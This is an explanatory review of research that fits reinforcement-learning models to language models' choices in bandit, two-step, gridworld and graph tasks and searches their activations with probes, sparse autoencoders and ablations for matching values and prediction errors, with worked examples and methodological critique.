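# Searching language models' activations for the prediction errors and values of fitted reinforcement-learning models

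## Prediction errors, values and the tools for reading activations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning from reward. Many of its algorithms keep a running estimate of how much reward an action will bring, called the action's value. After each outcome, they correct the estimate by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Psychologists and neuroscientists have used such algorithms for decades to model how animals and people learn. More recently, researchers have applied them to large language models.

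In the usual experiment, a language model plays a simple game, such as repeatedly choosing between two slot machines described in text and reading what it has won. Researchers then fit a standard learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, by adjusting its few free parameters until it predicts the language model's choices as well as it can. The fitted algorithm computes a value and a prediction error at every step of the game. If it predicts the choices well, researchers can ask whether those quantities are also present inside the language model.

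A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its weights do not change during the game, so any learning has to happen while the network processes a prompt that grows by a line or two each round (in-context learning). The network might track values as it learns, or it might make the same choices without tracking them. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, reported units in Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, whose activity follows the fitted prediction errors. How much such a finding shows depends on what the errors are, how the fit produces them, and what each method of reading a network can establish.

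### Values, errors and choices

The simplest case is the bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit" in a casino. The player faces one or more slot machines, called arms, and nothing changes from one trial to the next except what the player knows. The learner keeps a value Q(a) for each arm a and updates it after every pull by the delta rule:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a))

Here r is the reward just received, and the arrow means the new value replaces the old one. The difference r − Q(a) is the prediction error, written δ. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each error changes the value. Psychologists call this rule the Rescorla–Wagner model, after a 1972 account of conditioning.

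Take a single arm, a learning rate of 0.5, a starting value of 0, and the rewards 1, 0 and 1.

| Trial | Value before | Reward | Prediction error δ | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The first and third trials pay the same reward but produce different errors, because the learner expected more on the third.

Many tasks have more than one state, and an action may pay nothing now but lead somewhere good. Q-learning handles this by giving a value Q(s, a) to each action a in each state s, and by counting the prospects of the next state s′ as part of the outcome:

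δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts compared with immediate reward. In this form, δ is called the temporal-difference error, or TD error. Suppose an action gives no reward but leads to a state whose best action has a value of 8. With γ at 0.99, the outcome counts as 0.99 × 8 = 7.92. If the first action's current value is 5, the error is 2.92, and the value rises even though no reward has arrived. With γ at 0, only immediate reward counts, so this myopic model would settle on a value of 0 for the same action, however good the next state is. A bandit has no later state, so Q-learning reduces to the delta rule.

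Values alone do not predict choices. For that the learner needs a choice rule, and the usual one is softmax:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. The inverse temperature β controls how strictly choices follow values. At β = 0 the learner picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the action with the highest value.

### Fitting the learner to a series of choices

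For any α and β, the learner assigns a probability to each choice the player made. The product of these probabilities over all trials is the likelihood of the series of choices, and maximum-likelihood fitting searches for the α and β that make it largest.

The three-trial example shows how this works. Put the arm from the table beside a second arm that the player never picks, so that its value stays at 0, and set β to 2. The learner then gives the first arm a probability of 0.50 on trial 1, 0.73 on trial 2 and 0.62 on trial 3. The likelihood of three picks in a row is the product, about 0.23. A learning rate of 0.1 would give 0.15, so of the two 0.5 fits better. In practice researchers maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into a sum:

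log L = Σ log P(choice on trial t, given all earlier choices and rewards)

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) explains that summing the logarithms of many small probabilities usually avoids the rounding to zero that can occur when a computer multiplies them. It also advises starting the search for the best-fitting parameters from many different points, since an optimiser can stop at a peak that is not the highest.

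The researcher then runs the learner once more with the best α and β. The learner follows the player's choices and rewards instead of making its own choices, and the researcher records Q and δ at every trial. This produces a cognitive fit and two series of numbers like the last two columns of the table. Researchers later look for these series in the network. The series are calculated on the assumption that the fitted rule describes the player, rather than measured, and a different rule would have produced different series from the same game.

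*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports such a fit for DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5, which newer models have since replaced. Each model played a space explorer choosing between Planet X and Planet Y. A visit earned 100 gold coins or nothing, and the prompt listed every earlier visit with its result. The model had to answer with a single character, which left no room for written reasoning. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials, at four settings of the parameters that control how randomly a model samples its output.

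When both planets gave a reward a quarter of the time, people in earlier work split their visits about evenly. The language models almost always visited planet X first and then tended to stay with one planet. At the strictest sampling setting, at least four-fifths of the visits went to one planet in between 90 and 97 per cent of runs. When one planet gave rewards three times as often as the other, the models found the better planet and rarely visited the other.

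Wang and colleagues fitted the delta rule with softmax, starting all values at zero. They used a hierarchical Bayesian method rather than plain maximum likelihood, estimating each run's parameters together with the distribution that all the runs' parameters come from. The typical learning rates were low, at 0.09 to 0.22 with equal planets and 0.17 to 0.33 with unequal ones. The inverse temperature had an upper limit of 5 and came out above 4.98 everywhere except for Gemini-2.5 at the most random setting, where it was about 0.93. They conclude that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically, so a choice that wins early by luck becomes a habit.

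It is less clear how far to trust the second half of that conclusion. Wilson and Collins say that a parameter estimate at its limit is often, but not always, a warning sign. The three-trial example suggests why β reaches its limit here. The player picked the same arm every time, so raising β always improves the fit, and the estimate rises until it reaches the limit. Wang and colleagues interpret the estimates at the limit as a sign of real determinism, but they also name a wrongly specified learner as a possibility for later work to check.

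A simple calculation supports the second reading, at least for equal planets. If a win counts as 1, a planet that wins a quarter of the time has a value of around 0.25. Against a rival at 0, a learner with an inverse temperature of 5 would choose that planet again 78 per cent of the time. DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 at the strictest setting stayed after about 97 per cent of losses. The fitted learner also has no preference before the first win, when both values are zero, whereas the language models nearly always began with X. Something besides learned value therefore seems to have made the models repeat their choices. One candidate is a choice kernel, Wilson and Collins's term for a running record of recent choices that makes repetition more likely whatever the reward.

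This is a general problem, because model comparison ranks only the models included in it. Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, used simulated data to show that reinforcement-learning models that leave out part of the behaviour can still pass standard tests of fit. Wilson and Collins retell an example from Palminteri and colleagues in which a simulated reinforcement learner performed a task where the good option turned bad partway through. A choice kernel, which ignores reward, fitted the learner's choices better than a rule that stays after a win and switches after a loss. Simulating the choice kernel on the task exposed the mistake, since it could not follow the reversal.

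### Fitted errors in brain research

The idea of looking inside a learner for the quantities in a learning rule comes from neuroscience. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared the TD error with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that earlier work had tied to reward. In an untrained monkey, the neurons fired a short burst when a drop of juice arrived. After days of training in which a light preceded the juice, they fired the burst when the light appeared and did not respond to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

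The TD error behaves the same way. Schultz and colleagues write it at each time t as δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t), where V(t) is the discounted reward still expected at time t. The error is positive when a light unexpectedly predicts juice, zero when expected juice arrives, and negative when expected juice does not arrive. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded this way.

With single neurons and a handful of trial types, a researcher could see the match by eye. People in brain imaging studies learn at different speeds from different sequences of reward, so researchers needed estimates for each trial, which they got from a fitted learning model. *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* (Wilson and Niv, 2015) describes the usual steps: choose a learning model, fit it to each person's choices, generate the value and the error for every trial, and use these as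 regressors, the series that a statistical model tries to match to the brain signal. *Policy Adjustment in a Dynamic Economic Game*, an imaging study from 2006, used this method and found that fitted prediction errors correlate with activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain. Research on language models uses the same procedure, with activations in place of the brain signal.

Wilson and Niv also showed that if the fit gets the learning rate wrong, the estimated effect equals the true effect multiplied by the correlation between the right series and the wrong one, once both have the same variance. That correlation tends to be very high. In the three-trial example, a learning rate of 0.1 produces the errors 1, −0.1 and 0.91, which correlate at 0.997 with the errors for a rate of 0.5. When Wilson and Niv reanalysed two published imaging datasets with learning rates from 0.01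 to 1, the results hardly changed.

So a somewhat wrong α, such as the bandit fits may contain, need not spoil a search for the signal. The same insensitivity means that finding the signal says little about which α, or even which learner, is the right one. Wilson and Niv urge extreme caution in deciding whether a brain area carries a prediction error or merely the outcome. (The errors in the table correlate at 0.99 with the bare rewards.)

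Neuroscientists later tested whether dopamine activity causes learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a test based on blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a light fully predicts food learns nothing about a sound added to the light, because there is no prediction error. Steinberg and colleagues used light-sensitive proteins to activate rats' dopamine neurons during such a task, and the rats did learn about the added cue. This is much stronger evidence than a matching firing pattern, but the prediction-error account does not fit every finding. Dopamine release climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, which the standard TD error does not predict, and the activity of many dopamine neurons does not resemble a prediction error at all.

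### Where a value could be in a transformer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Each part takes the token's current vector as input and adds its result to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and it carries everything one block passes to later blocks. Llama 3 70B has 80 blocks, and each token's vector has 8,192 numbers, so there are more than 650,000 numbers to search per token across all the blocks.

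After the last block, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. In a bandit game the names of the arms are tokens, and the network's probabilities for "X" and "Y" correspond to the softmax probabilities of the fitted learner. The residual stream at the token just before the choice is a sensible place to look for values, because by then the network has processed the whole history of rewards and is about to produce a choice. Researchers need access to the network's internals to do this. Wang and colleagues used the providers' programming interfaces, which returned choices but no activations.

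### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

The most direct method is the probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from activations. Probes are often plain linear or logistic regressions, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes. To probe for value, a researcher collects the residual-stream vector h and the fitted Q at many choice points, then finds weights w and a constant b that make w·h + b as close as possible to Q. If the prediction still works on games not used to fit the probe, the quantity is decodable. The researcher has to choose the quantity beforehand, and the probe can combine all 8,192 numbers in h in whatever way improves the prediction.

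A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a target. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few active units out of a large set, in the hope that single units will correspond to single meaningful things. These units are SAE features; some papers call them latents. With x for the activation, f for the list of features and x̂ for the reconstruction, the version in *SAGE* (2025), a paper on explaining such features automatically, amounts to:

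f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + d

W and D are matrices, and b, c and d are constant vectors, all of which the SAE learns. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the features, multiplied by a weight λ, which penalizes having many features on at once. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the trade-off. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy its input without separating anything, and if λ is too large, it discards information. Demircan and colleagues use a variant that squares the sum in the second term.

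The SAE's training loss does not include prediction errors. The researcher correlates every feature with the fitted prediction errors after training and keeps the best match. A strong match with a single feature is in one respect more striking than a successful probe, because the SAE was not trained to find it. However, picking the best of thousands of features makes a chance match more likely. With either method, decoding can succeed even when the network does not compute the variable.

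Probes and SAEs analyse a network's activations without changing them. In an intervention, researchers change the activations during processing and record the effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes this as one of the most direct ways to distinguish a feature that influences behaviour from one that only correlates with it.

Ablation sets a feature or an activation to zero. Some papers call it a lesion, by analogy with brain damage. To ablate an SAE feature, the researcher encodes the activation, sets the feature to zero, decodes the rest, and runs the remaining layers of the network on the altered vector. If choices get worse, the network depended on something in that feature.

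Steering means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream, or raising or lowering a feature's activation. A common method is to take the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, as *Negative Before Positive* (2026) does in a study of emotional tone. In a bandit task, these could be prompts in which an arm has just given a high reward and prompts in which it has not. Adding the difference should then make the network act as though the arm were better than its past rewards indicate.

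Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. For example, two prompts might differ only in the last reward, with rewards 1, 0, 1 in the first and 1, 0, 0 in the second, giving the arm fitted values of 0.625 and 0.125. The researcher runs the network on the second prompt but inserts, at one block, the activation from the first. If the network's preference for the arm rises to its level under the first prompt, that block carried the information that made the difference. Repeating this at each block shows which blocks carry the information.

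### Decodable, used, or updated by the rule

"The network represents prediction errors" can mean several things, each requiring different evidence. The weakest claim is that the quantity is decodable, meaning that a probe or a single feature predicts the fitted series. For the arm in the table, something in the activations would follow the sequence 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 as the game proceeds, and would still match the fitted series on games that weren't used to find it. A correlation or a probe can show this.

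A stronger claim is that the quantity affects choices. A value could be readable from the residual stream even if the network does not use it to choose an arm. Only an intervention can settle this, and its effect should be both measurable and in the right direction. Raising the decoded value of an arm should make the network choose that arm more often. A drop in performance alone is weak evidence, because damage to almost any part of a network can make its choices worse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, adds that the results of such tests are established only for the inputs tested.

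The strongest claim is that the network updates the quantity by the fitted rule, so that each prediction error changes the value and the new value is used to compute the next error. Being able to decode the value or steer choices with it does not show that the network does this. The final value in the table, 0.625, is also a weighted sum of the three rewards, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.125 × 1, with the latest first. Because the prompt contains all three rewards, attention could compute that sum in one step, without the network computing any prediction error.

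An intervention could in principle distinguish the two. Suppose a researcher doubles the error signal at the second outcome, from −0.5 to −1. A network that carries its values forward by the delta rule would have a value of 0 after that trial instead of 0.25, and 0.5 after the next trial instead of 0.625. A network that recomputes each value from the rewards in the prompt would still have 0.625 after that next trial.

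## Sparse-autoencoder features that correlate with fitted prediction errors

Demircan and colleagues searched Llama 3 70B for learning signals in three tasks. Llama played a small game for points, predicted the moves of other learners in a grid, and read random walks on a graph without rewards. For each task, they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and looked for features whose activations correlated with the prediction errors of a reinforcement-learning model.

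### The two-step task

The game is a simplified version of the two-step task, which psychologists use to study how people choose. In each episode, Llama first picks left or right, which earns no points but leads to one of two states, described in the prompt as seeing an apple or seeing an orange. Llama then picks left or right again, receives some points, and the episode ends. The same choices always lead to the same fruit and the same points. In one episode of the sample prompt, for example, the player picks left, sees an apple, picks right and gets 9 points.

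Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes each. A random policy made the choices in the first seven episodes to expose Llama to a range of outcomes. After that, the researchers sampled each action from Llama's probabilities. Llama earned significantly more than chance and often found the best route. The smaller version, with 8 billion parameters, stayed near chance, and the researchers dropped it from the later analyses.

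The Q-learning model fit Llama's choices best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better). The myopic model scored 2,864, and a repetition model, which predicts each choice from how often Llama had picked that action in that state before, scored 5,745.

To see where the first two models differ, suppose Llama takes the 9-point route three times in a row. The table gives the errors when all values start at zero, using the learning rate of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.99 that Demircan and colleagues report for this task.

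| Episode | First choice, Q-learning | First choice, myopic | Second choice, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0 | 8.10 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 0 | 7.29 |

Both models learn the second choice in the same way. At the first choice, the myopic model's values stay at zero, so it always gives left and right a probability of one half each. The Q-learning model gradually gives a higher probability to the move that leads to the better fruit. The comparison therefore tests whether Llama heads for the better fruit, and the scores indicate that it does.

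Q-learning's advantage over the myopic model is reliable but modest. Its lead of 135 averages 1.35 per game, so the choices in an average game are about four times as likely under Q-learning. A paired test across the 100 games gave t(99) = −3.40, p = 0.001, and the mean difference was about a third of a standard deviation. If the per-game differences are roughly normally distributed, the myopic model fitted better in more than a third of the games.

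Neither model predicts individual choices very well. Random guessing would score about 3,190 over the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself. If the published scores cover only those choices, Q-learning gave Llama's actual choice a probability of about 0.55 on average, and the myopic model gave it 0.54. If the scores also include the random episodes, the figures are 0.63 and 0.62. Some of the inaccuracy is unavoidable, because the researchers sampled Llama's actions and no model can predict sampling noise. Still, the prediction errors used in the search come from a learner that accounts for only part of Llama's behavior.

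The repetition model was a weak baseline. It did worse than chance, so it cannot have had a freely fitted inverse temperature β, which would have let it match chance at β = 0. Its poor score shows that Llama did not simply copy its most frequent choices, but it does not rule out some influence of habit. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model, since pretrained language models tend to repeat themselves.

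### From 80 autoencoders to one feature

The researchers recorded the residual stream at the word "pick", the last token before each action, saving one vector from the output of each of the 80 blocks. They also ran two other versions of the game, one where the rewards changed partway through and one where the moves began to lead to different fruit. In a game that never changes, a learner's errors shrink towards zero once it knows the outcomes, which leaves little variation for a feature to correlate with. A sudden change makes the errors large again.

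This gave 18,000 vectors per block, the number that 100 games of 60 choices in each of three versions would produce. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each block's vectors, with 30 passes through the data. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, twice the length of the vectors it reconstructed. They then correlated the features with the Q-learning model's errors and kept the best match in each block. The best match overall was a feature in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58.

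With a correlation of 0.58, a straight-line prediction from the feature accounts for about a third of the variation in the errors. The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. The 80 autoencoders have about 1.3 million features in total, but at most a few dozen varied at any one block, so the number of candidates was closer to two thousand. Even the best of two thousand unrelated features would be unlikely to reach 0.58 over so many recordings, unless the structure of the game made the feature and the errors vary together.

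That last possibility is harder to dismiss. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that, in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, a few SAE features correlate strongly with properties of the task, such as the number of marked tokens, although ablating them barely reduces accuracy. Demircan and colleagues also ablated their feature, and they plotted it against the errors in individual games. It jumped after unexpected rewards and unexpected fruit, much as the errors did. These jumps are the study's best correlational evidence that the feature follows surprise rather than, say, prompt length.

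The same search also found features correlated with the myopic values and with the Q-values, and both kinds emerged gradually over the blocks. In several games, the activation of a feature matching the value of going left fell late in the game along with that value, as expected when Llama reaches a state where left is the worse choice.

For this search, Demircan and colleagues averaged the TD error over the last four transitions, which in this game means two episodes, instead of using the ordinary TD error. A single error of 8 among zeros would appear in the averaged series as roughly 2 for four choices in a row. They argue that a transformer can draw on many past episodes at once, so an average over several transitions is a reasonable model of how it would learn.

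This argument has some merit because the activations were recorded at the word "pick", before the outcome of the coming choice is known. An error readable at that point has to concern earlier outcomes, and an average over recent transitions could persist until then. Such an average differs from the dopamine burst in Schultz's monkeys, which came at the moment of the surprise.

The researchers chose a window of four because it gave a good fit to Llama's behaviour and to its representations. This means they tuned the error series partly to match the activations, then chose the feature that matched it best, and they describe no check on games kept out of the search. The correlation would probably be somewhat lower on new games with the window fixed in advance. It is hard to tell how much lower, because the paper compares the shapes of the error series for different windows but not the correlations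 each one gives.

### Predicting the moves of another learner

In the second task, Llama predicted the moves of other agents instead of choosing its own. Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to cross a 5 by 5 grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal. An agent gained a point for reaching the goal and lost a point for every other step. The agents made some moves at random, less and less often over the first 15 episodes, and after that always took the move with the highest value. Llama's input was the record of an agent's positions, moves and rewards. The researchers measured its learning by the probability it gave to the agent's next move over the first 320 steps.

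In this design, the agent that produced the record actually computed the values and errors. This is an advantage over the two-step task, where they are estimated from a fit to Llama's choices. But a network could predict the agent's moves without learning in the same way as the agent.

Llama's predictions improved as the record grew. Copying the agents' earlier moves would produce the same improvement, since the agents settle into a routine, so the researchers tested whether the rewards mattered. Llama's predictions got worse when the same moves were shown with random rewards. Removing the rewards did not hurt its predictions while the agents were exploring, but made them somewhat worse later on. Swapping the plus and minus signs had an even smaller effect. Both losses were a few percentage points. Llama clearly used the rewards, but much of its accuracy in this grid did not depend on them.

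The correlations were higher than in the two-step task. Throughout the network, features correlated more strongly with the Q-values of the agent that produced the record than with myopic values or the values of an agent trained on random rewards. The same was true of the TD errors in most blocks, although some features also correlated highly with the myopic errors. The researchers chose four features to ablate, each in a different block from block 40 onwards and each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error.

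In the grid, the researchers averaged the error over the entire history rather than over four transitions. This makes the series smoother and therefore easier to match, so the increase from 0.58 to 0.75 is not evidence of a stronger learning signal.

### The look-up model

A simpler rule than Q-learning can also learn to prefer the route to the better fruit. A reviewer of the paper proposed one, which Demircan and colleagues call the look-up model. It stores only the episode with the highest total reward so far and computes no prediction errors. If that episode passed through the current state, the model favours the action taken there, and a softmax with a fitted temperature turns this preference into probabilities. In the two-step task, suppose the best episode so far was left, apple, right, 9 points. The look-up model then prefers left at the start and right at the apple, and has no preference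 at the orange.

Q-learning predicted Llama's choices in the two-step task better than the look-up model did. In the 5 by 5 grid, however, the look-up model's predictions were very similar to Llama's. Since every episode starts from the same square and the agents settle on one path, the best episode contains nearly every situation that comes up later.

To distinguish Q-learning from look-up, the researchers built a 7 by 7 grid and started each episode from a random square. The look-up model's predictions stayed near chance, while Llama's improved as before. The difference was clearest in squares that an agent had crossed earlier from a different starting point, where the look-up model's predictions were random. Llama gave the agent's moves there much higher probabilities, close to those of a Q-learning agent that sometimes explores. The features also correlated better with Q-values than with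 the look-up model's values in both grids, and by a wider margin in the larger one.

This is good evidence against the look-up model, but the larger grid put that model at a severe disadvantage. Every step loses a point, so the best episode will usually be one that started close to the goal. Such an episode crosses only a few of the 49 squares and gives no guidance in the rest. A rule that searched all earlier episodes for the current square and favoured moves that had led to good results would have done much better. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studies memory-based strategies in transformers that learn to navigate gridworlds and branching mazes.

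The prompt also gives the agent's position as coordinates. If the goal stays in the same place, a network that had worked out the goal's coordinates could predict moves towards it from any square without having learned the value of any square. On the 7 by 7 grid, this strategy and Q-learning predict the same moves once the agent has learned the way, so the task can't be used to distinguish them.

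### Learning a graph without rewards

A learner can also use prediction errors to learn where it is likely to go next, even when no reward is involved. What it learns is the successor representation, a table M with one row and one column for every state. The entry M(s, s′) is the number of visits to s′ that the learner expects after starting in s, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[Σ γᵗ 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s]

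The sum runs over all time steps t from zero, E is the expected value, and the indicator 1(sₜ = s′) is one when the learner is in s′ at time t and zero otherwise. Suppose a walk always goes from A to B to C and then stops. With γ at 0.5, the row for A is 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The first entry is 1 because the starting state counts as a visit. A transition matrix, which holds only the probabilities of the next step, would have 0, 1 and 0 in that row.

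The TD rule for M has the same form as the rule for values, but the error now has one entry for every state:

δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

Here s is the state the learner has just left, s′ is the state it has entered, and M(s, ·) is the row for s. The vector 1ₛ replaces the reward and has a one in the position for s and zeros elsewhere. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of δ to the row for s.

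Demircan and colleagues tested this on a graph with 15 nodes in three communities of five, where every node has four neighbours. In each community, two bottleneck nodes have a link to another community, and the other three link only to nodes in their own. Each node was assigned an everyday word, such as "cake" or "horse". Llama saw a sequence of 401 words produced by a random walk on the graph and had to predict the next word. There were 20 walks, each with newly assigned words.

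After about 100 steps, Llama predicted the next word correctly 24.3 per cent of the time. The ceiling is 25 per cent because the walk moves to each of four neighbours equally often. Knowing each node's neighbours is enough to reach this accuracy, but the successor representation also captures how likely the walk is to reach nodes more than one step away. For example, a community's two bottleneck nodes are not directly linked, and neither are a bottleneck node and the inner nodes of the community next door, so the transition matrix has a zero for both kinds of pair. But a walk starting at one bottleneck node has a 3 in 16 chance of being at the other after two steps, compared with 1 in 16 for any particular inner node next door.

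Llama's activations suggest that it represents this wider structure. When the researchers projected the activations onto a plane, the arrangement of the nodes grew more similar to that of the successor representation in later blocks. A linear classifier could distinguish bottleneck nodes from the others from about block 20 onwards. The researchers trained the classifier on all but one of the walks and tested it on the remaining one, so it could not rely on the words themselves.

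They then trained autoencoders on the activations at the comma after each word, this time with 8,192 features per block, and compared two learners. The first learned the successor representation from TD errors. The second estimated the transition matrix by counting transitions and, instead of an error, computed surprise, which measures how improbable each step was under its current estimates. For every node, they found the feature that correlated best with the corresponding column of each table, then averaged these correlations. Across blocks, the average peaked at 0.62 for the successor representation and 0.49 for the transition matrix. For the learning signals, it peaked at 0.60 for the TD errors and 0.18 for surprise. A second similarity measure, which compares whole sets of activations without an autoencoder, ranked the learners in the same order.

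The result for the tables is weak evidence about how Llama learns, because a learner can reach the successor representation without TD errors. It can count transitions, work out where two steps lead, then three, and add up the results with a discount. The case for TD learning rests mainly on the large gap between 0.60 and 0.18. But a counting learner might produce signals other than surprise, so a poor match with surprise doesn't rule out counting.

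Studies of similar tasks suggest that the geometry is real. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave Llama 3.1 8B random walks over unrelated words arranged in a grid or a ring, and found that its representations of the words came to reflect the arrangement. Good next-word predictions could simply come from induction heads, which are attention heads that copy what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. But *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports that when walks from a ring and a grid were mixed in a single prompt, the responses depended on the structure of each graph in a way that induction heads would not produce.

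It is less clear whether language models make much use of this geometry. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that, in a version of the task, models had difficulty predicting a valid next word after several intervening tokens, even though the geometry had formed.

### Replications in Gemma and Qwen

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses with two other open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. The results in the grid and graph tasks closely matched those for Llama. Gemma and Qwen played the two-step task less well than Llama, and the reinforcement-learning models predicted their choices less accurately, but the feature correlations were still similar.

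The two-step result could mean that all three networks compute something like a prediction error, and that Gemma and Qwen are worse at using it to make good choices. Alternatively, a network that tracks recent points and detects changes in them might have features that correlate with the errors whatever strategy it uses to choose, because the errors are a function of the choices, fruits and points in the game record. If the features match the errors just as closely in a network whose behaviour the learner describes poorly, the match cannot be strong evidence that the network learns as the learner does.

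No failed replication of these correlations seems to have appeared by December 2026. The existing replications are by the original researchers and cover behaviour and correlations but not the ablations.

### Uncertainty and empowerment in a crafting game

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used the same kind of search for two quantities that guide exploration in the video game Little Alchemy 2. A player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to discover new ones, up to a total of 720. Only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations produce anything, so guessing soon stops working.

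A player can explore by trying elements they have rarely used. Pan and colleagues measure this with an uncertainty score for each element:

U = √(log T / (t + 1))

T is the number of trials so far, and t is the number of times the player has chosen the element. After 100 trials, an element the player has never used scores 2.15, and one used nine times scores 0.68. A player can also look for elements that open up many further combinations, a property called empowerment. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. The empowerment scores came from a neural network used in an earlier study of human players. Pan and colleagues adjusted these scores after each trial, raising an element's score after a discovery and lowering it after a failure.

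The two scores were computed first, and a regression then estimated how much each one influenced the choice of elements. Neither score is a prediction error or comes from a cognitive model fit like the one used in the two-step task. The uncertainty score has no free parameters.

People discovered 42 elements on average over 500 trials. Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25 and GPT-4o discovered 35. Two models trained to reason at length before answering did much better, with 85 for DeepSeek-R1 and 177 for OpenAI's o1. In the regression, empowerment had almost no weight for most of the language models, which relied on uncertainty. Only o1 had a higher weight on empowerment than people did. All four models are now well behind the best available.

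Pan and colleagues then asked whether Llama lacked a representation of empowerment or had one and failed to use it. They trained an autoencoder on each layer's activations for the elements available in each trial, and took the features that correlated best with uncertainty and with empowerment. In Llama 3.1 70B, the highest correlation with uncertainty was 0.73, at layer 2, and the highest with empowerment was 0.55, at layer 72. They also used each feature to predict whether Llama would pick the element, to find where the choice is represented. The largest regression weight, 1.08, was at layer 1. They infer from this order that Llama may think "too fast", settling on a choice in its first layers before it has processed empowerment.

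The correlations suggest that Llama has some information about empowerment that it hardly uses. The inference about timing is much weaker, because Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, and information at layer 72 still passes through eight more before the network produces an answer. The layer where a correlation peaks also isn't necessarily where the network first computes the quantity or where it uses it.

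A simpler explanation of the early peak for uncertainty and choice may be that the features only mark particular words. After one or two layers, a word's activation still depends largely on which word it is. The uncertainty score is a function of how often Llama has picked the element. If Llama has lasting preferences for certain elements, a feature that marks those words will predict both its choices and the elements' uncertainty scores, even if Llama doesn't calculate uncertainty.

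Pan and colleagues also ran the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, where the correlations peaked at layer 7 for uncertainty, layer 15 for choices and layer 22 for empowerment. Empowerment again peaked last, but choices no longer peaked together with uncertainty at the very start of the network. A peak for choices near the middle fits less well with the idea of a decision in the first layers. Like Demircan and colleagues, they then ablated the best-matching features.

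Later work has moved away from matching single features to the variables of a learning model. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025; NeurIPS 2026) had six language models play slot machines and choose between investments. In two open-weight models, it used small sets of SAE features, recorded at the moment of decision, to predict gambling-like habits. These habits are patterns in the behaviour itself, so the method does not depend on a fitted learner being correct. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) did look for TD errors, but with trained probes instead of autoencoders. They estimated the errors from how often a language model went on to solve a problem correctly.

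## Probes trained to read out values and prediction errors

The autoencoder searches matched the fitted prediction errors to one feature at a time. A probe is trained to predict the errors directly and can combine many activation coordinates.

A probe can combine several features, which is useful for prediction errors because they can be negative, whereas an SAE feature is either zero or positive. The errors in the three-trial example were 1, −0.5 and 0.75. A network might represent positive errors in one feature, with activations 1, 0 and 0.75, and the size of negative errors in another, with activations 0, 0.5 and 0. Neither feature equals the error on all three trials, but a probe that subtracts the second from the first recovers it exactly.

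A probe can fit its training data even when the activations don't encode the signal. One hundred games of the two-step task give 6,000 choices, but each of Llama's activation vectors has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe has more weights than examples and can fit almost any series perfectly, including random numbers. Researchers therefore test probes on data kept out of training, and often penalise large weights. Some also compare their probes' scores with those of control probes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which probes for the probabilities of the hidden states behind a sequence, uses controls trained on shuffled and random targets.

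A probe can pass these tests and still do part of the computation itself. The final value in the example is a weighted sum of the three rewards. If three coordinates store the rewards, a linear probe can supply the weights and give the right value in every new three-trial game, even though the network never computed the sum.

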